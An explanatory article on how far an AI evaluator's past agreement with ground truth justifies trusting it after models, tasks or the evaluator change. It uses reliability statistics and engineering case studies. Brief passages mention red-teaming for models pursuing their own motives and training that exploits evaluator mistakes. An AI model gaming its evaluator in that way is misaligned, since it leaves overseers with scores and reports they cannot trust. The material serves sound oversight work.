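# How much a strong past record should raise trust in an AI evaluator

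## What is an AI evaluator, and what does its track record measure?

An AI evaluator is an automated system that people rely on to grade what another AI system produces or does. Its verdict can be a score, a choice between two answers, or a flag that marks an output as bad. People used to do most of this grading, and their judgment is still the usual standard, but they are slow and expensive and often disagree. Older automatic methods, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, work poorly on essays or advice, where many different answers are good. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can follow written instructions for grading such work, and they are faster and cheaper than human graders.

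Companies and researchers adopted many AI evaluators because they had agreed with human experts. Anyone who oversees AI systems has to decide how much that past agreement should count once the models, the tasks or the evaluator itself has changed.

### Judges, reward models and red-teaming systems

A judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade outputs or to choose the better of two. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing being evaluated, C is everything else the judge receives (instructions, a scoring guide, perhaps a reference answer), and ŷ is the verdict. For example, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, a question about how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life, along with answers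 from two chatbots. The first answer repeated a phrase about the money supply three times, while the second explained effects on interest rates, inflation and jobs. GPT-4 chose the second and gave its reasons.

Some newer judges also gather evidence before they decide, for instance by running the code they are grading or looking up a claim. Their tools are part of the evaluator, just like the model and the prompt.

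A reward model gives an output a numerical score, which developers use to train another model. OpenAI built one in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Human labellers ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learned to give higher-ranked answers higher scores. The usual formula sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is an answer's score, so equal scores mean 50% and a one-point lead means about 73%. OpenAI then trained the language model to write answers that scored well.

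A red-teaming system tries to provoke failures in a model and reports which attempts succeeded. In 2022, DeepMind researchers had one language model write test questions for a chatbot and used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to pick out tens of thousands of offensive replies. Developers now look for more elaborate failures. In summer 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran simulations on models from six developers, including itself, to look for models that carry out harmful requests or pursue motives of their own (Anthropic, 2026).

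According to You and colleagues, developers use AI judges to rank models, to supply rewards in reinforcement learning (training by trial and score), and to filter machine-written text before other models train on it. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point to hundreds of documented deployments in commercial systems.

Public claims about AI progress can depend on evaluators too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, offers figures for the public debate over whether to slow AI down. One is the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, which Anthropic estimated using ratings from its own models. The estimate, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, was that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from 1% in March, though it runs no part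 of it fully autonomously. If the rating models overstate Claude's role, 26% is too high. Checking this would require comparing a sample of the ratings with the views of people who know the work. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such metrics.

### How a record is made

An evaluator's track record consists of the past verdicts that someone checked against ground truth, together with the results of those checks. Ground truth is the answer the evaluator should have given. It can come from experts, from a solution that a computer can check, or from a later outcome, such as whether software crashed. The simplest summary of the record is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the verdict matches ground truth.

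Zheng and colleagues produced the best-known record of this sort in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories from writing to mathematics. Six models answered the questions. Then 58 experts, mostly graduate students, each compared pairs of answers on at least 20 questions, which yielded about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and an answer had to win both times to count as the winner. Where neither side called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of votes, compared with 81% agreement among the experts themselves.

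With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time, compared with 63% agreement between humans. GPT-4 and the humans agreed about 70% of the time when the two models being compared were close in quality, and nearly always when one was far better. An evaluator's agreement rate can therefore change depending on which models are compared, even if its skill stays the same.

The human votes were also open to dispute. When an expert's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the expert GPT-4's reasoning. The experts found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of the disagreements may have been human mistakes, or GPT-4's explanations may just have been persuasive, and it's impossible to tell which from the vote counts alone.

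Stronger judges have not improved on the earlier 85%. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench and found agreement rates between 79% and 85%. Because experts agree among themselves only 81% of the time, the benchmark leaves little room for a better judge to score higher. The researchers also ran the same judges on JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct answers, and scores ranged from 65% to 96%. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were less than a percentage point apart on MT-Bench but scored 66% and 96% on JudgeBench, a gap that no one could have predicted from their MT-Bench results.

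Raw agreement includes some luck, since two graders who toss coins agree half the time. The standard correction is Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e). Here p_o is the agreement rate the graders actually reached, and p_e is the rate they would reach by luck alone. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Norman and colleagues put "85% agreement" on MT-Bench at a κ of about 0.48. Part of this large drop probably comes from ties, because the 85% figure excludes them and the κ seems to include them. Without ties, if the two answers win equally often, chance agreement is 50% and 85% agreement gives κ = 0.70. With ties counted and chance agreement at a third, the 66% figure gives κ = 0.49. Even a high κ can coexist with a systematic bias, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first.

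How the sample is chosen matters as much as the arithmetic. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often a system will fail in use. Fault-finding tests deliberately favour hard or suspicious cases, so their failure rate doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary work. Zhao cites an old study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. The number of successful attacks in a red-teaming report has the same limitation, because it doesn't show how often users would encounter them. Any record also omits mistakes in work that nobody checked.

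### Error rates and base rates

An agreement rate weights all mistakes equally, although a missed danger and a false alarm have very different consequences. For an evaluator that flags bad outputs, four quantities describe its performance more fully.

- The true positive rate is the share of bad outputs that the evaluator flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake.
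- The base rate is the share of all outputs that are bad.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right.

Precision is usually what an overseer with a flag on the screen wants to know, and it depends on the other three. Write t for the true positive rate, f for the false positive rate and b for the base rate. Then

precision = t·b / (t·b + f·(1 − b)).

Suppose an evaluator catches 95% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. The table shows its results on 100,000 outputs when 10% of them are bad and when 0.1% are.

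| | 10% of outputs bad | 0.1% of outputs bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 10,000 | 100 |
| Bad outputs flagged | 9,500 | 95 |
| Good outputs flagged | 1,800 | 1,998 |
| Precision | 84% | 4.5% |
| Agreement rate | 97.7% | 98.0% |

The evaluator is the same in both columns, with the same prompt and the same two error rates. But its flags are right five times in six in the first setting and wrong about 21 times in 22 in the second, where good outputs are so numerous that the 2% flagged by mistake far outnumber the few real catches. The agreement rate still rises slightly. A program that never flagged anything would have an even higher agreement rate in the second setting, 99.9%, while catching nothing. Cohen's kappa does reflect the change, falling from 0.88 to 0.08.

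False positives make totals misleading, just as they do single flags. In the second column the evaluator flags 2.1% of outputs, about twenty times the true share of bad outputs. Subtracting f from the flagged share and dividing by t − f gives the correct figure of 0.1%, but this requires a very precise value for f. If the false positive rate has risen unnoticed from 2% to 2.1%, the corrected estimate is 0.2%, double the true share. An estimate such as Anthropic's 26% concerns something far more common, so a small error in the rating models would distort it much less in proportion.

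The events that safety monitoring looks for are usually rare. Anthropic also disclosed, as KSL reported, that it screens every action its AI agents take before the action goes ahead, and that the screening blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August, or more than 21,000. A false positive rate of 2% would have produced some 20 million blocks, so if nearly all the actions were harmless, the real rate is at most about 0.002%. That is impressively low, but it doesn't show whether most of the 21,000 blocks were right or wrong. The blocking rate also doesn't show how many harmful actions got through.

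### What can change between the record and its use

Zhao expresses a system's chance of failure as a sum over all the cases it might receive, with each case weighted by how often it occurs in use. Two people can therefore see different failure rates from identical software because they use it on different cases. An evaluator's error rate likewise depends on the cases it judges. A record is specific to a regime, the conditions under which it was made: what the evaluator judged, which version did the judging, to what standard, and under what incentives. Any of these conditions can change by the time people rely on the record.

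- The models judged: a newer model may make subtler mistakes than any in the old sample.
- The tasks: skill at grading essays does not guarantee skill at grading proofs, or a day's work by a software agent.
- The base rate: as bad outputs become rarer, a larger share of flags is false, even if both error rates hold steady.
- The evaluator's version: a new underlying model, prompt or scoring guide can make a different grader under the old name.
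- The standard: an evaluator that matched experts on helpfulness, the main concern of MT-Bench, has no record yet on safety.
- The incentives: once developers train a model to score well, the training can favour outputs that exploit the evaluator's mistakes.

An input shift is a change in the cases while the evaluator stays the same. A judge change is a change in the evaluator itself. Drift is an evaluator's loss of agreement with the intended standard over time, whatever the cause. The causes are hard to separate when several things change together. If Anthropic upgraded both the Claude model that does its research and the one that rates that research in the same month, a jump from 26% to 35% could come from the work, the rater, or both.

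## How much does a good record prove, before and after conditions change?

A record without mistakes leaves room for some error, even if the same version of the evaluator is still judging the same kinds of cases to the same standard. How much error it leaves room for depends mainly on the number of cases in the record.

### The rule of three

Take a judge that made no mistakes in 300 checked cases. If its true error rate is p, and a mistake on one case makes a mistake on the next neither more nor less likely, then the chance of n correct verdicts in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians ask which error rates would have made such a run unlikely, and by convention they draw the line at a chance of 5%:

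(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an AI judge gets all n test cases right, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 cases the bound is 1%, because a judge that errs more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of getting them all right. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 cases are too few to show it.

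Raising the confidence level to 99% changes the 3 to 4.6, so the same bound takes more cases. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a program that handles 4,602 test demands without failing, which supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence. Mistakes raise the bound. At 95% confidence, one mistake in 300 cases puts it at about 1.6%, and three put it at about 2.6%.

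AI judges rarely have spotless records on ordinary grading. Even the best disagree with experts on 15% of MT-Bench votes. The rule is more useful for a single kind of serious mistake, such as approving an answer that explains how to make a weapon. Only dangerous answers then count as cases, because the judge can't make this mistake on a safe answer. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, it takes about 300,000 answers to supply 300 cases, and someone has to find them without relying on the judge.

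### Failures too rare to test for

When failures are very rare, a system needs an enormous record to show that it is safe. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how large that record would be for driverless cars. American traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred test cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without one would support the same claim about injuries. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only setting an upper limit, would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

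*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a post to an engineers' mailing list, called the 400-year figure "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. A bigger fleet does shorten the wait, but the evidence then arrives only after 100,000 cars are on the road, too late to help decide whether to allow them there. With AI evaluators, the scarce resource is the time experts have to check the verdicts.

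The robotaxi company Waymo has now come close to RAND's distance. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026 and, by the company's estimate, had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. That distance is ample for a claim about injuries. Under RAND's calculation, it would support a claim about deaths only if nobody had died and the cars, their software and the roads had stayed the same throughout.

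Littlewood and Strigini had made the general argument in 1993, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. In a message that Jones quotes, Strigini restated it using the claim that an airliner has less than one chance in a billion of an accident per flying hour. By the rule of three, testing that claim would take 3 billion hours without an accident, or about 340,000 years of flight for one aircraft. An airliner's flying hours before certification therefore add almost nothing to the confidence engineers already had. Littlewood and Strigini also found that the other evidence offered for such claims was too weak to support them.

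A clean record doesn't guarantee an equally long clean future, either. Suppose every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely at the start. After n clean cases, the chance that the next n will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is about one half when n is large.

When the evidence for a reliability claim is in doubt, engineers sometimes make a weaker claim. In the early 1990s, as Bishop and colleagues recount, the designers of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor wanted software that would fail to shut the reactor down at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler backup system. Regulators accepted the weaker claim, and extensive testing later supported it. Similarly, an overseer who has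 a second, independent check on an AI's outputs can accept a weaker claim about the AI evaluator's reliability.

Prior knowledge can also shorten the test. Bayesian inference, the standard way of combining prior knowledge with test results, starts from a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before testing. It multiplies each probability by the chance that that rate would have produced the observed record, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this to RAND's problem in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. An engineer who is 90% confident, before any road test, that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as they are. An engineer who starts only 10% confident that the car is a hundred times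 safer would need 476 million.

RAND's 275 million miles falls between the two. The engineer's 95% is the probability that the car is good enough, while RAND's 95% means that a car worse than human drivers would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean run. Both calculations treat every mile as a separate and equally informative trial.

### Correlated and easy cases

A record of 300 verdicts often contains much less evidence than 300 independent trials would. Suppose it consists of 30 questions with ten nearly identical answers to each. If the judge handles all ten alike, it has passed only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on its error rate is 9.5% instead of 1%. The MT-Bench record is somewhat similar. It averages about 37 human votes on each of its 80 questions, so a judge that misinterprets one question can get dozens of votes wrong.

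A clean record on mostly easy cases is also weak evidence about hard ones. If 285 of the 300 cases were easy and 15 were hard, an overseer can be 95% confident only that the judge's error rate on hard cases is below about 18%. If the judge then moves to work where half the cases are hard, the overseer can rule out only an overall error rate above about 9%, even assuming the judge never errs on the easy ones.

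Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied what happens when an assessor is unsure whether trials are independent. Their model has two unknowns: the overall probability of failure, x, and the probability that a trial fails if the previous one did, λ. If trials are independent, λ equals x, and if failures cluster, λ is larger. In one example, an assessor is 75% confident that a program fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to establish that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor is certain the trials are independent, confidence climbs towards 100% with each clean test. If the assessor gives clustering even a modest probability, the lowest confidence the evidence justifies rises at first but then falls as clean tests accumulate.

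The fall occurs, even though no test has gone wrong, because a very long clean run has possible explanations other than a good program. The test cases may have been unusually easy, or the answer key may be faulty, so that some failures were marked as successes (the next section covers such undetected errors). As the run grows, these explanations become more likely relative to the possibility that the program is very good but has a small, ordinary failure rate.

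A clean record can justify more confidence in a program that might be perfect, but Salako and Zhao find that this confidence is also limited. If θ is the prior probability that the program is perfect and d is the prior probability that outcomes cluster, the guaranteed confidence never exceeds about θ/(θ + d), however long the program runs without failure. With θ = 0.7 and an illustrative d = 0.1, the limit is 87.5%.

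In some of their scenarios, an assessor is more confident after seeing a few failures than after seeing none. This makes sense if the main worry is that the test would pass anything, because a failure that the checkers catch, followed by more successes, shows that the test can detect something. Similarly, a handful of documented mistakes in an evaluator's record is some evidence that the people checking it were paying attention. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite this line of work for the more general warning that even small departures from independence can change the conclusions significantly.

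### Past use as evidence in new conditions

Engineers who reuse parts and software faced the problem of changed conditions long before AI evaluators existed. In a proven-in-use argument, they claim that a component is safe enough for a new application because it has worked well in earlier ones. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past operation as evidence only if an identical system was used in identical conditions.

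There are good reasons to be strict about relying on a past record. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) describes how the European rocket Ariane 5 flew with guidance software written for Ariane 4. The older rocket flew 116 times between 1988 and 2003, and the software caused none of its three losses. Engineers relied on the software's good history and cut back on testing it for the new rocket. But Ariane 5 had a different flight path and accelerated faster horizontally, which produced a number the software could not convert. The main and backup computers both crashed, the autopilot treated their diagnostic messages as flight data, and the first launch failed on June 4, 1996. Even if the rocket had not changed, 116 flights without a software failure would only have shown that the failure rate was below about 2.5%.

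Conditions changed gradually for the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. By Schäbe and Braband's rough count, the machines had performed about 50,000 treatments before the first known accident. From that record, the rule of three would put the accident rate below about 1 in 17,000, but six accidents occurred over roughly the next 50,000 treatments, or about 1 in 8,000. One of the software faults responsible had existed from the start, but it appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators needed practice to type that fast. The record from their first years on the machine therefore could not show what would happen once they typed faster.

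Schäbe and Braband conclude that a proven-in-use argument needs a representative environment, similar components, and a complete log of failures and hours in use. They add that a component with a bug fix usually counts as a different one. Under this rule, an AI evaluator's past record would stop counting each time someone edited its prompt.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, call the terms of IEC 61508 "too Draconian". They accept that after any change, however small, past results are no longer a sample of the process the assessor wants to predict. Small changes can also ruin a system's reliability, but they rarely do. The old evidence is therefore still relevant, though less so, and it is hard to work out how much less. Discarding it does the most harm where evidence is already too scarce, as it is for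 very rare failures.

Waymo's record in different cities supports this middle position. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study covering 50 million miles, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) breaks the result down by city. The crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above, though the cars drove few miles there. Someone who knew only the Phoenix figure would have correctly predicted that the cars would crash less often than human drivers in San Francisco, but would have greatly overestimated the difference. Teoh and colleagues limit their findings to the vehicles they studied.

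### Reasoning from an old regime to a new one

Salako, Strigini and Zhao quantify this reduced relevance using conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone has beliefs that detailed. People tend to fill the gaps with a mathematically convenient curve, which may add optimism that no evidence supports. The conservative method needs only the few beliefs that an assessor can defend. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable result.

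Bishop and colleagues introduced the idea with an expert who is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and states no other beliefs. The least favourable prior consistent with this puts 99% probability on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 and 1% on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1%. Nearly all of this comes from the expert's 1% doubt, so lowering the claimed failure rate tenfold would hardly change the total. A few successful demands would help a great deal, since they rule out a system that always fails.

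For a change of conditions, Salako and colleagues call the old regime A and the new one B. Their method has five steps.

1. Choose the claim to test, for example that the failure rate in B is at most 1 in 1,000.
2. State the partial beliefs. One is θ, the probability that the failure rate meets a stricter target, which the assessor may hold for A alone or for both regimes. The other is φ (phi), the probability that the failure rate in B is no higher than in A.
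3. Consider all the priors, over pairs of failure rates for A and B, that satisfy these beliefs.
4. Update each prior on the evidence. A pair of rates (a, b) gains or loses weight in proportion to (1 − a)^m × (1 − b)^n, where m is the number of clean runs in A and n is the number in B.
5. Report the lowest confidence in the claim that any of these priors yields.

When φ is greater than θ and both are high, the least favourable prior puts all its weight on four possibilities. The table gives their probabilities for θ = 0.8 in both regimes and φ = 0.9. "Just misses" means a failure rate barely above the limit in the claim.

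| Possibility | Prior probability | Effect of a long clean record in A |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both meet the strict target | 0.7 | loses a little weight |
| A and B both just miss the limit | 0.1 | loses most of its weight |
| A is nearly perfect, B just misses the limit | 0.1 | loses almost no weight |
| A always fails, B meets the strict target | 0.1 | disappears after one clean run |

Clean runs in A make it unlikely that both regimes just miss the limit. But only evidence from B can reduce the probability that A is nearly perfect while B falls short, because a clean record in A is what we would expect in that case. The prior probability of that case is 1 − φ, the assessor's doubt about the change.

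*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) works through an example with these same values of θ and φ. A driverless car has operated in a city through autumn and winter (A) and will now operate there in spring and summer (B). The strict target is one failure in 10,000 driving scenarios, and the claim is that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000. With 200 scenarios in B without a failure and none from A, the reported guaranteed confidence in the claim is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from A raises this only to about 0.899, the same gain as about 120 more from B, and further scenarios from A add little.

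Even this modest gain may be overstated. With the same inputs, the 2021 formula of Salako and colleagues gives about 0.83 without the old evidence and 0.85 with it. The four-possibility prior in the table satisfies all the stated beliefs and produces these lower figures, so 0.899 can't be the minimum.

When the claim is demanding, small differences in φ can greatly change how much new evidence is needed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues considered a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in City A, which is enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers there. If the company is certain that City B is no more dangerous for the car (φ = 1), it needs no more miles. At φ = 0.99 it needs 19 million clean miles in City B, and at φ = 0.8 it needs 170 million, more than twice what City A required from scratch. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor began with 90% confidence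 that the car met its safety target in City A, but for City B has only the weaker belief that the car is probably no less safe there than in City A.

Strangely, the method can also lower the guaranteed confidence in B as the clean record in A grows. In the vehicle calculations of Salako and colleagues, this happens beyond about 500 million clean miles in A, the point at which those miles help most. As A's record improves, more weight shifts to the possibility that A is nearly perfect while B just misses the limit. Salako and colleagues expect readers to reject this belief because experience seldom supports it, but nothing the assessor said rules it out. They advise going back to the evidence to see whether it justifies a further belief, such as a link between good performance in A and good performance in B.

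The least favourable prior is a cautious reading of what the assessor was willing to state. As Salako and Muhammad point out, it doesn't describe what the assessor thinks. It also depends on the claim, so a prior that is the worst case for "the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000" can be too lenient for "the next 1,000 runs will all succeed".

### Where φ comes from

Salako and colleagues suggest estimating φ from the history of similar changes. Bug fixes, for example, usually make software more reliable but sometimes introduce new bugs. The share of past fixes that reduced reliability is a reasonable starting value for 1 − φ. If a company had compared its judges with experts before and after 40 updates and found lower accuracy after four of them, it could start with φ = 0.9 for the next update.

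The kind of change can also justify a high φ. If engineers add an independent safety monitor to an old system, the new system should fail only where both the old system and the monitor fail. Similarly, an overseer can add a second AI judge and count an output as flagged if either judge flags it. The pair will almost certainly miss no more bad outputs than the first judge did alone, but it will probably raise more false alarms, so the overseer needs a separate φ for each kind of error.

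If the old record came from more demanding cases than the new work will involve, performance should hold up or improve. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply this reasoning to the seasons, because dangerous scenarios made up 14% of driving in autumn and winter and 9% in spring and summer. This is a sensible reason for optimism, but no formula leads from those percentages to φ = 0.9. Another assessor could choose 0.8 or 0.95 from the same figures.

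### A worked example for a judge

The numbers in this example are an illustration and come from no experiment. A judge had an error rate of 2% in the old regime, with so many checked cases that this figure is practically certain. Its overseers now want to use it on a new kind of task, and they set φ at 0.9. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the judge still errs 2% of the time if things are no worse, and 30% of the time if they are worse. The expected error rate is

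0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 1.8% + 3.0% = 4.8%.

More data from the old conditions can make the 2% more precise, but it doesn't affect the 3 percentage points that come from doubt about the change. Even if the judge had never made a mistake under the old conditions, its expected error rate under the new ones would be 3%.

Fresh labels, which are ground-truth answers that people collect in the new regime, bear directly on this doubt. Suppose that experts check ten of the judge's new verdicts and find all ten correct. A judge with a 2% error rate manages this 82% of the time (0.98^10), and a judge with a 30% error rate only 2.8% of the time (0.7^10). The updated φ is

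0.9 × 0.817 / (0.9 × 0.817 + 0.1 × 0.028) ≈ 0.996,

and the expected error rate falls to about 2.1%. The table adds the results for one and two mistakes.

| Fresh labels | Updated φ | Expected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 4.8% |
| 10 correct | 0.996 | 2.1% |
| 9 correct, 1 wrong | 0.93 | 4.1% |
| 8 correct, 2 wrong | 0.37 | 19.6% |

A single mistake undoes most of the gain, although a judge that is as good as before will make at least one mistake in ten judgments about 18% of the time. After two mistakes, the judge has more likely than not become worse, however long its old record was.

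Ten labels work this well because a 30% error rate is easy to notice. If the worse error rate were 5%, ten correct labels would raise φ only from 0.90 to about 0.92. Reaching 0.996 would take around 280 labels on average if the judge still erred 2% of the time. Relying on any one verdict would be less risky, since the expected error rate before any labels were checked would be only 2.3%. But over a million verdicts, a rise from 2% to 5% means 30,000 more mistakes, and a small sample of fresh labels would probably not reveal the increase.

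Overseers who don't want to guess how bad the worse case is can use the conservative method and assume the least favourable one. Before any fresh labels, the least favourable case is a judge that is always wrong, which gives an expected error rate of 1.8% + 10% = 11.8%. Ten correct labels rule out such a judge. The least favourable case is then an error rate of about 11%, high enough to do harm but low enough to pass ten checks fairly often, and the expected error rate falls to about 2.4%. Ten correct labels therefore remove most of the risk under either assumption.

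The labels also make the result depend less on the overseers' original guess. If the overseers had started from φ = 0.5 instead of 0.9, with a 30% error rate in the worse case, the expected error rate would have been 16% before the labels and 2.9% after them. This is a good reason to extend trust in stages, with some checking at each stage.

### Limits of the method

The choice of φ is a judgment, however careful the mathematics. In the published examples, there is some reason to think the new conditions are no harder than the old ones, such as better weather or an improved design. An overseer who moves a judge from grading short essays to grading a day's work by a software agent has no such reason, so a φ of 0.9 would be a guess. Salako and colleagues found that different ways of expressing confidence in an improvement can lead to noticeably different conclusions, and they call it "unethical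 and dangerous" to choose among them by their results. An overseer who sets φ before looking at what it implies is less likely to do this.

The two-regime formulas also assume that failures are independent, and they cover only failure-free records. That restriction to failure-free records suits a nuclear shutdown system, which engineers fix and test afresh after any failure, but not most AI judges, which regularly make mistakes. The simple calculation in the judge example can handle mistakes, but it still needs independent cases. If the ten fresh labels all came from one question template, and the judge treated them alike, they would count as a single label, and φ would rise only from 0.90 to about 0.93.

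## Which errors never enter the record?

Every bound on an evaluator's error rate depends on the checked cases being a fair sample of its work. They often aren't, because someone chose which evaluator to report, which verdicts to check or which cases to keep. Such choices tend to leave out errors more often than successes. A larger record doesn't correct this bias if the same choices shaped all of it.

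### Choosing the best of many judges

Suppose a company tests 20 judges on 200 cases each and adopts the one with the highest score. Suppose also that all 20 are really 80% accurate, so only luck separates their scores. The standard deviation of a score, roughly its typical distance from the true rate, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 2.8 percentage points.

A single judge has about a 4% chance of scoring 85% or more. If the judges' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is almost 60%. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is about

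80% + 1.87 × 2.8 ≈ 85%.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The company expects 15 mistakes in every 100 verdicts and gets 20.

In practice, judges often fail on the same cases, which shrinks the excess because bad luck then lowers all the scores together. If any two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.5, the winner would score just under 84%. Larger tests also shrink the excess, but *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) shows that it shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many.

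Retesting the winner on a second set that played no part in the choice removes the excess. Its luck on the first 200 cases doesn't carry over to 200 new ones, so its expected score there is 80%. One retest can still be several points too high or too low, but it is no longer biased upward. If the company dislikes the result and uses the new scores to pick a different judge, it needs a third set to test that judge.

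Xu and colleagues measured the effect on 14 benchmarks for AI models. They split each benchmark's tasks at random, found the top model on one half and rescored it on the other. The two scores differed by 2.4 points on average. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks, they estimated that luck accounted for 0.9 points of the leaders' 79.2% score. The top score there rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

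A search for a good judge can involve far more than 20 candidates. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, tried 4,480 combinations of model, prompt and settings, first testing each on 400 instructions. If all the combinations had been equally good and their mistakes independent, the best would have scored about nine points too high in that round. The researchers retested the leading candidates on larger samples, then reported results on 3,000 instructions not used in the search. Their largest judge agreed with humans 49% of the time. Choosing at random between the two answers and a tie would have agreed 33% of the time, and always picking the longer answer 42%.

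Researchers can also fix the whole procedure before they see the test cases. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) developed a method on 120 questions, froze the prompts and the decision rule, and ran everything once on 30 new questions. Choosing among four candidate answers, the judge picked a correct one for three questions, while a majority vote got six right. Thirty questions are too few to measure that gap well, but nobody could have tuned the judge to them. With preregistration, researchers also publish or deposit their plan in advance, so that others can see whether they kept to it.

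Another option is to combine judges instead of picking the best one. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports that estimating how far to trust each of the 38 judges tested on JudgeBench, then combining them all, gave better predictions than using the best judge from each of nine model families.

Investors face the same problem with funds, because those that do badly tend to close. Brown and colleagues (1992) showed in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* that these closures can make past returns seem to predict future ones. Suppose there are 200 funds whose managers have no skill. Each year, 100 cautious funds gain or lose 1% on a coin toss, and 100 bold funds gain or lose 20%. Any fund that loses 20% closes. After two years, the 100 cautious funds remain, but only about 25 bold ones do, each with two big gains. The 25 best survivors in the first year are therefore also the 25 best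 in the second, which looks like lasting skill to anyone who never sees the 75 that closed. Brown and colleagues found that the effect could be strong enough to explain the evidence then available that fund returns were predictable.

### Checking only what the evaluator flags

Overseers often check only the outputs an evaluator flags, because flags are few and each may require action. If an evaluator flags 500 of 100,000 outputs, and experts examine all 500 and find that 480 are bad, its precision is 96%. Any bad outputs it missed are among the other 99,500, which nobody examined.

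| Bad outputs among the 99,500 unflagged | Precision | Share of bad outputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96% | 4% |
| 480 | 96% | 50% |
| 4,320 | 96% | 90% |

The experts would see the same record in all three cases. At least one audit of safety judges has this gap, because the auditors labelled only flagged outputs and so could not record errors on unflagged ones.

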